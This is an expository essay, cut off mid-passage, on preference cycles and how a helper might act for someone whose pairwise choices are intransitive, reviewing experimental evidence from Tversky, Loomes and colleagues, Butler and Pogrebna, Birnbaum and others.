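# Helping people whose preferences form a cycle, and the experimental evidence for preference cycles

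## What a preference cycle is, and why it leaves a helper without a target

A person has a preference cycle when she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists and decision theorists usually describe what someone wants by ranking her options from best to worst, but a cycle has no best or worst option. Experimenters have nonetheless recorded choices that form cycles. These cycles are a problem for helpers, meaning people or systems that choose or advise on someone else's behalf, such as a friend, a planner, an adviser, or perhaps a machine assistant. A helper naturally aims to get someone what she prefers, but when her preferences form a cycle, she prefers some other option to any the helper could choose.

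### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which means that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another. Someone who strictly prefers A to B likes A better, so she can't also strictly prefer B to A. If she likes the two equally, she is indifferent. She weakly prefers A to B if she likes A at least as much as B, which covers both strict preference and indifference. Her preference relation consists of all these comparisons over some set of options. It is complete if she has a view on every pair, and transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

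A complete preference relation fails transitivity exactly when it contains a cycle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) give a short proof in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. Suppose a person weakly prefers A to B and B to C, but does not weakly prefer A to C. Because her preferences are complete, she must strictly prefer C to A, which completes the cycle.

Their definition requires only one strict step in the loop, so it includes some fairly harmless cases. For example, suppose a drinker is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one more grain of sugar than the last. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Her preferences aren't transitive, but someone serving her can still choose the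 unsweetened cup, because she doesn't prefer any other cup to it. Cycles that are strict at every step are harder to deal with, and "cycle" means that kind from here on.

A utility function assigns one number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as scores of 300, 7 and −5, and neither set measures pleasure.

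Now take a finite set of options and a list of strict choices between pairs of them. A utility function fits the list exactly when the list contains no cycle. One direction is immediate. If she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the numbers would have to satisfy

$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),$$

and no number is greater than itself.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Start at any option and step to one that she picked over it, then to one that she picked over that, and so on. The walk can't come back to an option it has already visited, since the return would complete a cycle. The options are finite, so the walk has to stop, and it stops at an option that nothing beats. Give that option the highest number, take it off the list, and repeat with the rest. If she picked x over y, then y can't come off the list while x is still on it, so x always ends up with the higher number.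 Lecture slides from Columbia University contain a related theorem, with a proof by induction on the number of options, for complete and transitive preferences that may include ties. (Infinite sets need further conditions, which a choice among a few flats doesn't raise.)

### One lease to sign

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and has three on her list.

| Flat | Rent per month | Commute |
|---|---|---|
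| A | £900 | 40 minutes |
| B | £1,000 | 32 minutes |
| C | £1,100 | 24 minutes |

Suppose a woman compares three flats, two at a time. She takes the cheaper one unless the commutes differ by more than 10 minutes, in which case she takes the one with the shorter commute. Flat A is the cheapest and has the longest commute, while flat C is the most expensive and has the shortest. The commutes from A and B differ by 8 minutes, so she picks A over B. Those from B and C also differ by 8 minutes, so she picks B over C. But those from A and C differ by 16 minutes, so she picks C over A. Each choice is ordinary, but together they form a cycle.

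A helper must now sign one lease for her. She has already said that she would take C over A, A over B, and B over C, so whichever lease the helper signs, she would rather have another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a preference relation of this kind "does not guide choice at all".

If the helper shows her all three flats, she may well pick one, and her pick is worth knowing. But it will conflict with one of her earlier answers, because for each flat there is another that she chooses over it when offered only those two. Her rule for pairs doesn't settle what she should do with three.

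A preference cycle rules out a utility function but may still leave a best option. With only the three flats in a cycle, she has neither. Suppose we add a flat D at £850 with a 20-minute commute. By her rule D beats each of the others, so the helper can choose D and ignore the cycle among A, B and C. Her choices still fit no utility function, because the cycle remains. Livson and Prokopenko likewise distinguish a cycle that runs through every option, which leaves no best option, from a cycle among only some of them, which may leave a clear winner outside it. So a helper who finds a cycle should first check whether an option outside it beats all the others.

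The flat-hunter may have no real preferences among these flats, but that would only change what we call her answers. She would still have to choose a flat, and the three choices the helper has to go on would still form a cycle. One argument that she has no real preferences follows the philosopher Donald Davidson. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, he argued that we must read "preferred to" as transitive, just as we must read "longer than" as transitive if we are to measure length at all.

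### One person's cycle and a group's cycle

Cycles are better known from voting. Suppose three friends want to share one of the flats. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. When they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle although every voter has a consistent ranking.

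A helper working for the three friends faces a conflict between people. Each friend has a favourite flat and a utility function, so the helper knows what a good result would be for each of them, and can ask who should give way and how much each of them cares. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, describes three people choosing a shared snack. If one of them wants apples far more than the others want anything, and such desires can be measured in a common unit, then adding them up gives a ranking without a cycle, although majority voting still produces one. The single flat-hunter has no separate rankings to add up, or at least none that the helper can infer from her three answers.

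The two kinds of cycle can share a structure, which makes them easy to confuse. Muñoz shows that majority rule also cycles when the "voters" are dimensions of value in one agent's choice, so that an option wins if it is better in most respects. The flat-hunter's cycle comes instead from her 10-minute threshold. Majority rule wouldn't produce it, because her flats differ only in rent and commute, and in every pair the cheaper flat has the longer commute, so each vote would tie. Her cycle has the same form as an example Muñoz takes from the philosopher Toby Handfield, who invented the word "ertnog" for a comparison decided by height if two things differ in height by at least two inches, and by mass otherwise. Even where features do act like voters, fairness between voters has no obvious counterpart, because outvoting a feature doesn't wrong it.

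### What may lie behind the three answers

We know the flat-hunter's rule only because we were given it in the example. A real helper hears "A over B, B over C, C over A" and has to infer what lies behind those answers. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that view there would be little to infer, but economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A helper also has good reason to look beyond the answers, because at least four different things can produce them, and the right help may differ for each.

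She may have made a slip. Perhaps she ranks the flats A, B, C but misread the last question, was tired, or hardly cared. Livson and Prokopenko list the eight possible sets of answers to three strict pairwise questions, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Someone with a firm ranking who gets each answer wrong one time in ten, independently, would produce one about 9 times in 100. The remedy is to find the mistake and follow the corrected ranking. The helper has to ask again to find it, because reversing any one of the three answers restores a consistent ranking, and each reversal puts a different flat on top. If "C over A" was the slip, she wants A. If it was "A over B", she wants B, and if it was "B over C", she wants C.

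A change of mind can produce the same answers as a cycle. Say the flat-hunter compared A with B and B with C on Monday, when money was tight, and A with C on Thursday, after taking a job with early starts. Her three answers come from two different rankings, each of them consistent. The essay *Consistencies as meta preferences* gives an example. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose seems bound to waste her life in taxis. But if she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend her weekends in San Jose, the travelling makes sense. The helper should drop the flat-hunter's Monday answers and ask her those two questions again. But if her view changes with the day of the week, her latest answer is a poor guide to a year's tenancy, and the helper would do better to ask what she expects to want over the year.

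The cycle may also come from a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that changes what a person chooses without changing the options. Suppose the letting agent quoted monthly rents for the first two comparisons and daily rents for the third. The £200 that separates A from C becomes less than £7 a day, and the shorter commute looks cheap. This violates an assumption set out in Columbia University lecture slides on testing the utility model, that a person's choice depends only on the options in front of her and not on their order, a reference point or how long she has to think. Unlike a slip, a frame may well produce the same answer when the question is repeated in the same words. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay about machines that try to infer what people want, discusses the problems that presentation can cause, along with other human irrationalities that don't fit easily into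 a model of "true preferences + noise". The helper can quote every rent in the same form and check whether the cycle remains. That may not be enough, because monthly rents are a frame too, and somebody has to decide which presentation gives her the better view of what she is choosing.

Finally, her preferences may really form a cycle. In that case, she gives the same three answers next week, however the helper asks the questions, and she can state her rule and see nothing wrong with any single application of it. Muñoz discusses a dilemma of this sort reported by the philosopher Larry Temkin, who was deciding whether to put a fireplace in his house. The basic fireplace seemed worth $800, and the better one seemed worth $300 more, yet $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace. Nothing in the story suggests that he misread the options or was misled by their wording.

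This last case leaves a helper without a target. The essay *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* starts from an agent that reliably displays cycles and discusses how one might trade with it, help it or predict it. It treats detecting genuine inconsistency as a separate problem, but in practice the helper faces both, because telling a lasting cycle from noise takes repeated questions and some statistics. Whether she needs rescuing from the cycle itself is also disputable. She may only need protection from people who would exploit it with a money pump, a series of small paid trades that brings her back to her first flat with less money. If the helper has checked and the cycle is real, there is no mistaken answer to correct and no outdated one to discard. A lease still has to be signed, so the reason for choosing one flat has to come from something other than her three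 choices.

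## Ways of comparing options that produce cycles

The flat-hunter's preferences form a cycle because she compares flats feature by feature instead of giving each flat its own score, as a utility function would. Most explanations of preference cycles describe people who compare options this way.

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, wrote down a general form of that method. Suppose x and y are options with n features. For each feature, the person takes the difference in subjective value between x and y and converts it into an advantage or a disadvantage for x. She adds up the results and prefers x to y if

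$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\big(u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i)\big)>0.$$

Here $u_i(x_i)$ is the value she puts on the i-th feature of x, and the function $\phi_i$ sets how much a difference of a given size counts. An advantage for x counts as an equal disadvantage for y.

If every $\phi_i$ is a straight line through zero, a difference twice as large counts twice as much. The sum then rearranges into a score for x minus a score for y, so cycles are impossible. Tversky proved that with three or more features, no other shape guarantees transitivity. With two features the functions may curve, but both must curve in the same way. When these conditions fail, some conceivable options form a cycle. They may be options that nobody would ever offer her, so experimenters have had to search for options that produce cycles.

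### Counting attributes

One simple method is to count wins, which amounts to majority rule with the features as voters. The size of each difference doesn't matter.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The most intelligent partner was plain but well off, the best-looking one was poor, and the richest was only fairly intelligent. In every pair, one partner was better on two of the three attributes, and a student who chose by counting these advantages would have cyclic preferences. Seventeen students (27%) had cyclic preferences, all in the direction that counting predicts. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of students on average, but about half of those cycles would run in the opposite direction.

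May argued that utility theory can't reflect people's preferences, even approximately, in many economic situations. But Tversky listed May's study among several that had failed to detect a significant violation of transitivity in repeated choice. He wanted to see the same person make the same conflicting choices repeatedly.

### Ignoring small differences

The flat-hunter's rule is a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that one feature comes first, as the first letter does in a dictionary, and "semiorder" means that differences below some threshold don't count. Tversky's example is an employer who cares far more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, she picks the higher scorer. Otherwise, she picks the more experienced applicant. Like the flat-hunter, she can end up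 in a cycle.

Tversky designed five gambles to catch people using such a rule.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. He expected the same people to choose the better chance when comparing a and e, where the difference in chance is easy to see.

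He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs four times a session, 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make their earlier choices harder to remember. At the end of each session, each student played one of the gambles they had chosen for money. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

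Tversky tested the answers against weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, always in the expected direction, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One of them later described the method almost perfectly, as taking the higher prize when the gambles are close and the better chance when they are far apart. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

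Tversky was testing only whether reliable cycles can occur, and he selected these eight, so their results don't show how common such cycles are. Five of the original 18 is a fairer proportion, but it also depends on the gambles. When he gave 36 other students a short version of the task, 13 showed the screening pattern with the original gambles. Only 6 showed it when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10.

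In a second experiment, Tversky adapted the options to each person. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between hypothetical college applicants, each with a percentile rank for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen passed the screening. Tversky used their first answers to estimate how large a gap in intellectual ability had to be before it affected each student's choices, then built new applicants around that threshold and asked about every pair three times. About 31% of the triples were cyclic, compared with 20% expected from the best-fitting transitive model and 30% from the lexicographic semiorder. None of the students had noticed their cycles. When shown his, one student said he must have made a mistake, but after hearing the rule explained he called it a reasonable way to choose.

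Later research has weakened the case for this explanation. Early replications supported Tversky's findings on gambles, but more recent work has cast doubt on them, according to Ranyard and Taylor in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is still lacking. More direct evidence against the rule comes from Birnbaum (2010), who ran new tests with gambles and found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder. Lexicographic semiorders are therefore a poor general account of how people choose between gambles, though a minority may use one.

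### Comparing what might have happened

Regret theory treats the possible turns of events as the features. A gamble's payoff depends on which state of the world comes about, for instance which numbered ticket someone draws. The theory assumes that people compare what an option would pay in each state with what the other option would have paid in the same state. A person prefers x to y if

$$\sum_j p_j\,\Psi(x_j,y_j)>0,$$

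where $p_j$ is the probability of state j, and $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the two payoffs in that state. The function $\Psi$ is positive when the first payoff is larger, and swapping the payoffs changes only its sign. The assumption that produces cycles is regret aversion. For any payoffs x > y > z,

$$\Psi(x,z)>\Psi(x,y)+\Psi(y,z),$$

so one large gap counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up.

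Take three gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | £10 | £20 |
| B | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £10 | £20 | £30 |

Suppose someone compares two options by squaring the gap between them in each state, keeping its sign, and adding the results. A is ahead of B by £10 in two states and behind by £20 in the other, so the sum is 100 − 400 + 100 = −200, before multiplying by the common probability of one third. She therefore prefers B to A. The same arithmetic leads her to prefer C to B and A to C. Someone who preferred the option that paid more in the most states would also form a cycle, but in the opposite direction, because A pays more than B in two of the three states, as does B compared with C, and C compared with A.

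For regret-averse people the direction doesn't depend on using squares. Call the highest, middle and lowest payoffs in any column h, m and l. Compare A with B, B with C and C with A, and add up the three values of $\Psi$ for that column. In every column the total is

$$\Psi(h,m)+\Psi(m,l)-\Psi(h,l),$$

which regret aversion makes negative. Multiplying each column by its probability and adding the columns still gives a negative number, whether or not the states are equally likely. Now, someone who chose A over B, B over C and C over A would need all three comparisons to come out at zero or above, and three such numbers can't have a negative sum. The theory rules that cycle out. It allows the opposite one, B over A, C over B and A over C, though it doesn't say that everyone will show it.

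*Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) reports a test of this prediction on 200 people. Half answered questions about five triples of gambles, and the other half about five different triples. One triple consisted of a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. Each person chose once between the two gambles in each pair, and at the end a die roll picked one question to play for real money. To reduce careless cycles, the experimenters usually put all three questions from a triple on the same sheet, and they let people go back and change their answers.

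On each triple, between 14% and 29% of people formed a cycle. With the triple just described, 16 people out of 100 cycled in the direction that regret theory allows. They chose the 60% chance of £8 over the 30% chance of £18, the certain £4 over the chance of £8, and the chance of £18 over the certain £4. Two people cycled the other way. Cycles in the allowed direction were more common in all ten triples, and the difference was significant in seven. Across the whole experiment, 98 people cycled only in that direction, 19 only in the other, 11 in both, and 72 not at all.

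Loomes and colleagues base their argument on this imbalance, because people who don't care which gamble they get, or who make purely random mistakes, should produce the two cycles about equally often. This is a better argument than one from the overall number of cycles, but Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, point out that random errors around consistent preferences can also favour one direction. The display could also have affected choices, because it printed the £8 prize in two separate columns, and people tend to give a prize more weight when its probability is split up like that.

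### Preferring the likelier winner

Someone may also care only about which option is more likely to pay more, and not how much more it pays. Suppose gamble A pays £2, £4 or £9, gamble B pays £1, £6 or £8, and gamble C pays £3, £5 or £7. Each gamble's three payoffs are equally likely, and the gambles are drawn independently, so any pair has nine equally likely combinations of payoffs.

A's £2 and £4 are each higher than only one of B's payoffs, while its £9 is higher than all three, so A pays more than B in 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 of the nine combinations. B pays more than C in 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, and C pays more than A in 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, although all three pay £5 on average. This is an example of a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. They proved that in such a cycle of three, the smallest winning probability can't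 exceed about 61.8%.

Choosing this way is sometimes sensible. Butler and Pogrebna describe a fund manager who will reward the broker whose portfolio earns the most over the coming year. If two portfolios are competing, the broker should pick the one that is more likely to earn more. For some sets of three portfolios, applying that rule to each pair produces a cycle.

They used the paradox as a starting point for designing lotteries, which they tested on 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick. The lotteries were grouped into eleven triples, including a conventional one for comparison. The students chose between every pair in each triple, did other tasks, then chose between every pair again. They had to state a preference each time, and were paid real money based on one randomly drawn question.

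Leaving out the comparison triple, 26.5% of the sets of three answers were cycles. On its own that figure means little, since coin-tossing would give 25%. The variation between triples says more. Only 6% of the answers to the comparison triple were cyclic, while for the other ten the share ranged from 18% to 59%. The triple at the top of that range was

- X: two chances in three of £15, otherwise £3
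- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: one chance in three of £27, otherwise £5.

Someone who switches at random between consistent rankings can produce cycles at most 8 times in 27, or about 30%, so a share of 59% is hard to explain by random switching. The repeated answers are also evidence against it. Students gave the same three answers in both rounds on 366 of 1,000 occasions, and 117 of those repeated patterns were cycles. The half of the group who changed their minds least often also had more cycles, an average of 6.2 out of a possible 20, against 4.6 for the rest. If carelessness caused the cycles, we would expect the students who changed their minds more often to have had more of them.

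Yet the students mostly didn't choose the option more likely to win. Someone following that rule would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, but the most common pattern for this triple was Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Over the ten triples, about 19% of the answers formed cycles in this reverse direction and only 7% in the direction of the paradox that had inspired the design. Loomes and colleagues had also found cycles in the reverse direction, with people choosing the sure amount over the likely prize, the long shot over the sure amount, and the likely prize over the long shot. But Butler and Pogrebna had made the draws independent and avoided showing the options in columns of matching states, partly to avoid encouraging anticipated regret.

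Butler and Pogrebna also selected their lotteries carefully, and they say that choosing the amounts took guesswork and personal judgment. In a small pilot, 19 of 27 people had already cycled on the triple above. As with Tversky's gambles, a modest change in the numbers removed most of the effect. When the researchers swapped the lowest payoffs of X and Z and raised the top prize of Z from £27 to £30, cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

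### Choosing between sooner and later

Cycles can also arise when people choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. In the standard theory, people discount each payment for its delay and choose the one with the higher discounted value. Under this theory, a payment's value doesn't depend on the alternatives, so cycles can arise only by error.

Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, found a pattern of cycles that didn't fit this kind of scoring even with random error added. More than half of the choices in their experiment were intransitive. They explained the cycles with a version of Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, in which people take the larger payment if the amounts differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise take the earlier one. Suppose a person's threshold is £5. She takes £100 today over £104 in a month, and £104 in a month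 over £108 in two months, because each difference is below her threshold. But she takes £108 in two months over £100 today, because the £8 difference is above it. People whose choices were transitive seemed either to take the earlier payment every time or to apply a steady discount rate.

Preferences can also form a cycle without a threshold below which the person ignores differences. Scholten and Read, in *Discounting by Intervals*, start from the finding that discount rates tend to be higher when two payments are closer together. Say someone wants at least 10% extra for any one-month wait but only 15% for a two-month wait. She prefers £100 today to £109 in a month, since she would need £110. She prefers £109 in a month to £118 in two months, since she would need almost £120. But she prefers £118 in two months to £100 today, since she would need only £115, and this completes the cycle.

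It is unclear how many people have lasting cycles of either sort. In *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*, Scholten (2017) acknowledges that earlier tests of his own model of choices over time used each question only once and often pooled different people's answers. When other researchers had individuals repeat their choices, they rarely found stochastic intransitivity. The data in *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* didn't show systematic violations of transitivity either.

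### Gambles fitted to each subject

If a cycle appears only with the right numbers, and those numbers differ from person to person, an experiment that gives everyone the same gambles will miss most of the people who are capable of cycling. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) therefore measured each person's preferences first, then built gambles on which regret theory predicted that person would cycle.

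The experimenters recruited 54 students in Rotterdam and dropped four whose answers suggested confusion. They used a series of choices to find, for each student, five sums of money above €20 that rose in equal steps of subjective value. These sums averaged about €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90. A second series of choices measured whether each student gave extra weight to large gaps, as regret aversion requires. Of the remaining 50 students, 35 did.

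The students then faced 14 triples made from their own sums. In one triple, each gamble had three equally likely states. Gamble A was two steps better than B in one state and one step worse in each of the other two. B compared with C in the same way, as did C with A. A person who weighs every step equally would be indifferent between the gambles in each pair. But anyone who gives a two-step gap even slightly more weight than two one-step gaps combined must choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

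Only between 6% and 20% of students formed a cycle on any given triple, and never more than 10% formed the predicted one. Averaged over the triples, about 4% of answers formed the predicted cycle and 6% the opposite one, so the imbalance that Loomes and colleagues had relied on was absent. Measurement error could explain these results, since mistakes in the first stage carry over into the gambles. To check, Baillon and colleagues simulated 120,000 people who followed regret theory but made errors of various sizes. More than a quarter of the simulated answers were cyclic in every version, and about half were in the more realistic ones.

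These results count heavily against regret theory as an explanation of cycles, because the same students who had seemed regret-averse in the measurements formed few cycles in the tests. The predicted effect did appear weakly among students whose weighting of gaps was clearly nonlinear. Those who gave large gaps more extra weight formed more of the predicted cycles, but nobody formed more than three cycles of any kind. The measurements used gambles with two outcomes and the tests used gambles with three, and Baillon and colleagues concede that the harder task may have led students to use simpler rules.

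They also tested Loomes's perceived relative argument model, which developed from the idea that people ignore small differences. In this model, people give the larger of two opposing advantages more than its share of attention, and there is no sharp threshold. The students' answers implied that they did this on average, so the model also predicted cycles. Students who showed the tendency more strongly did form more of the predicted cycles, but its strength didn't help to predict their individual choices. Prospect theory predicted those choices better, though not perfectly. It lets a payoff's weight depend on its rank within the same gamble, but it values each gamble separately, so it is transitive.

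Baillon and colleagues left out the lexicographic semiorder, because their models assume that people take every payoff and probability into account. The case against it rests on results like Birnbaum's. They didn't address delays either. Their data do bear on counting, although they didn't set out to test it. In the seven triples with equally likely states, each gamble pays less than the next in two of the three states. Someone who counts states, or who backs the likelier winner, would therefore cycle in the opposite direction to the one regret theory predicts. On average, about 7% of students did, the same share that Butler and Pogrebna found for likelier-winner cycles among their own students. Choosing between marriage partners, as in May's study, may encourage counting in a way that choosing between sums of money doesn't, because looks and intelligence are harder to add up than money.

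Butler and Pogrebna's result for the three lotteries that produced the most cycles is still the hardest to explain away, because 26 of 100 students gave the same cycle in both rounds. The direction of the cycles fits regret theory, but that theory did badly when Baillon and colleagues measured it person by person. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people look mainly at the size of the prize when they compare a long shot with a certain sum, and switch to probabilities once the third lottery is added to the other two. They didn't measure thresholds or regret in individual students, so the rule behind those 26 cycles is still unknown.

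## Cycles produced by how the question is presented

A cycle is frame-induced if it arises only because of how someone presented the questions. The letting agent who mixed monthly and daily rents could produce one, even if the flat-hunter would choose consistently if all the rents were monthly or all were daily.

A single form of question can also produce a cycle if it hides small differences. Suppose the agent marks the flats on a map without giving the commutes in minutes. A and B look about equally far from her office, so she takes the cheaper one, and she does the same with B and C. The difference between A and C is obvious, so she takes the one with the shorter commute. She ignores differences of 8 minutes because she can't see them on the map, not because she has decided to.

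If a cycle remains when the helper asks every question in the same form, the helper can switch to a form that shows the differences between the options more clearly. If the cycle still remains, it probably comes from the way the person compares the options, or from chance. Experimenters have tried both keeping the form fixed and making the differences clearer.

### Pictures instead of numbers

Tversky's cards worked rather like the agent's map, because they showed the chance of winning only as part of a disc. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested how far the discs caused his cycles. They first gave his gambles to 417 students with the chances written as percentages. Each student chose from every pair twice, with the gambles' positions on the screen swapped. For gambles a, c and e, only five students twice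 gave the cycle that Tversky's rule predicts, and another five twice gave the opposite cycle. More than half (220) ranked the three by chance of winning both times. When another 327 students saw prizes 100 times as large, only one twice gave the predicted cycle, and one twice gave the opposite cycle.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez then used the discs again with new participants, 321 students and 340 people recruited online. They randomly chose who saw percentages next to the discs.

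| | Discs only | Discs with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 361 | 300 |
| Gave the predicted cycle both times | 11 | 3 |
| Met Tversky's screening standard | 81 | 36 |
| Estimated share with truly cyclic preferences | about 6% | 1–2% |

The estimates in the last row come from a model that uses people's repeated answers to separate errors from preferences. Removing the percentages clearly made cycles more common, but most people still had none.

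The experiment also tested why the discs matter. People may be using a lexicographic semiorder, which means they compare one feature at a time and ignore any feature on which the options are equal. Or the discs may merely create an illusion, so that people weigh prizes by their chances in the ordinary way but see two similar discs as the same. To separate these explanations, Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered the students a risky gamble that paid $7.25 or $1.25 and a safer one that paid $4.25 or $3.25. Both gambles had a 5% chance of the higher prize in one version and a 95% chance in the other. Someone who compares one feature at a time ignores the equal chances, so she should choose the same gamble in both versions. Someone who weighs prizes by their chances will probably take the safer gamble at 5% and the risky one at 95%.

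The students saw each version twice, and 190 of the 321 switched in this way both times. About 70% of the 37 students who had met Tversky's screening standard did the same. This is evidence for the illusion, but it isn't conclusive, because a person could weigh prizes by their chances here and still use a cruder rule for Tversky's gambles.

Even with discs alone, cycles were rarer than in Tversky's work. About 22% of people met his screening standard, compared with 36% of the students who took the short version of his task. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspect that his discs were harder to compare because he printed them on separate cards and rotated them differently, while theirs were lined up on a screen. But they also mention an experiment by Budescu and Weiss in which four of eleven people met the same standard after reading descriptions on a computer. The group was very small, but the result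 suggests that hard-to-read pictures aren't the only cause of cycles.

### Prizes listed twice

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden displayed their gambles in tables, with a column for each range of ticket numbers. In the triple described earlier, call the 30% chance of £18 A, the 60% chance of £8 B and the certain £4 C. When people chose between A and B, they saw something like this:

| Tickets | 1–30 | 31–60 | 61–100 |
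|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |

When they chose between B and C, they saw this:

| Tickets | 1–60 | 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| B | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 |

B is the same gamble in both tables, but one table lists its prize twice and the other lists it once. An event-splitting effect occurs if people give the prize more weight when it is listed twice.

For example, suppose that £18, £8 and £4 are worth 15, 8 and 5 points to someone. She multiplies these values by a weight that depends on the chance shown in each column. The weight is 0.4 for a 30% chance, 0.6 for a 60% chance and 1 for certainty. She chooses gamble B over A because B scores 8 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 6.4 and A scores 15 × 0.4 = 6. She chooses C over B because B now scores only 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 and C scores 5. She chooses A over C, by 6 to 5, which completes the cycle.

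More generally, write w for the weights and v for the values. Someone who chooses B over A, A over C and C over B in these displays must have

$$2w(0.3)\,v(8)>w(0.3)\,v(18)>v(4)>w(0.6)\,v(8).$$

The first term has to exceed the last, so the cycle occurs only if two separate 30% chances together get more weight than one 60% chance.

A helper can remove this cycle by listing the prize the same way every time, but the choice of display can change the ranking. In the example, the person ranks the options A, C, B if B's prize always appears once, and B, A, C if it always appears twice.

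Starmer and Sugden checked whether event-splitting explained the cycles in their earlier work with Loomes. Humphrey reports their results in *Non-transitive Choice* (1998), which was published as a journal article in 2001. With the original display, 12.2% of people formed the cycle that regret theory allows and 2.2% formed the opposite one. When each prize appeared equally often in every question, the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%, so event-splitting seemed to make almost no difference.

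Starmer and Sugden also showed each gamble as a separate strip, with each prize listed once. The cycles that regret theory allows then fell to around 9%. This agreed with Harless's suggestion, as he had found that signs of regret disappeared when gambles were shown as strips. Columns make it easy to compare what two gambles pay on the same ticket, which regret theory assumes people do.

Humphrey objected that a different group of people had seen each display. One question looked identical in two of the displays, but one group chose B significantly less often than the other. The groups seemed to differ in their attitudes to risk, which could have hidden an effect of event-splitting.

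So Humphrey gave every version to the same 80 people, mostly social science undergraduates in Nottingham. They answered 60 questions in random order on a computer, which showed all the gambles as strips, and at the end they played one randomly drawn question for real money. The first of the three sets of prizes was the triple above, the second raised those prizes by 75%, and the third had no certain payment. In each set, the middle prize (£8 in the first set) appeared in three ways, and the table gives the combined results.

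| How often the middle prize appeared | Cycles that regret theory allows | Opposite cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Twice against A, once against C | 39 of 240 | 4 of 240 |
| Twice against both | 27 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| Once against both | 24 of 240 | 3 of 240 |

Listing the prize consistently, whether once or twice, cut the total number of cycles by more than a third, from 43 to 27. That is probably the fairest estimate of event-splitting's contribution, but it is rough. Only one of the falls within a single set of prizes was statistically significant, from 14 people to 6. Humphrey also compared people's answers to individual questions across the listings, and only 2 of 21 comparisons showed a significant event-splitting effect.

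The remaining cycles still ran almost entirely in one direction, so uneven listing can't be the whole explanation. Columns can't be the whole explanation either, since Humphrey used strips throughout. He scored each question by how hard it was to compare the two strips ticket by ticket, and harder comparisons went with fewer cycles in only one of the three sets of prizes. He concluded that regret theory, together with some effect of the display, described the results best, but he doubted that people were anticipating regret, because in many of the questions they would never have found out what the other gamble would have paid.

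Humphrey repeated two of the triples later in the session, and about as many people formed cycles as before. But he reports only the totals, so the people who cycled the second time may not be the same ones. His results therefore show that some cycles remain when the display is consistent, but not that any one person's cycle lasts.

### Simplifying before choosing

People may also change the presentation for themselves. In the original version of prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), people edit the options before valuing them. They may merge identical prizes or drop trivial differences, and if one option is plainly at least as good as another in every respect, they take it without calculating.

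This last step can complete a cycle. Take the following gambles, which pay nothing on the remaining tickets:

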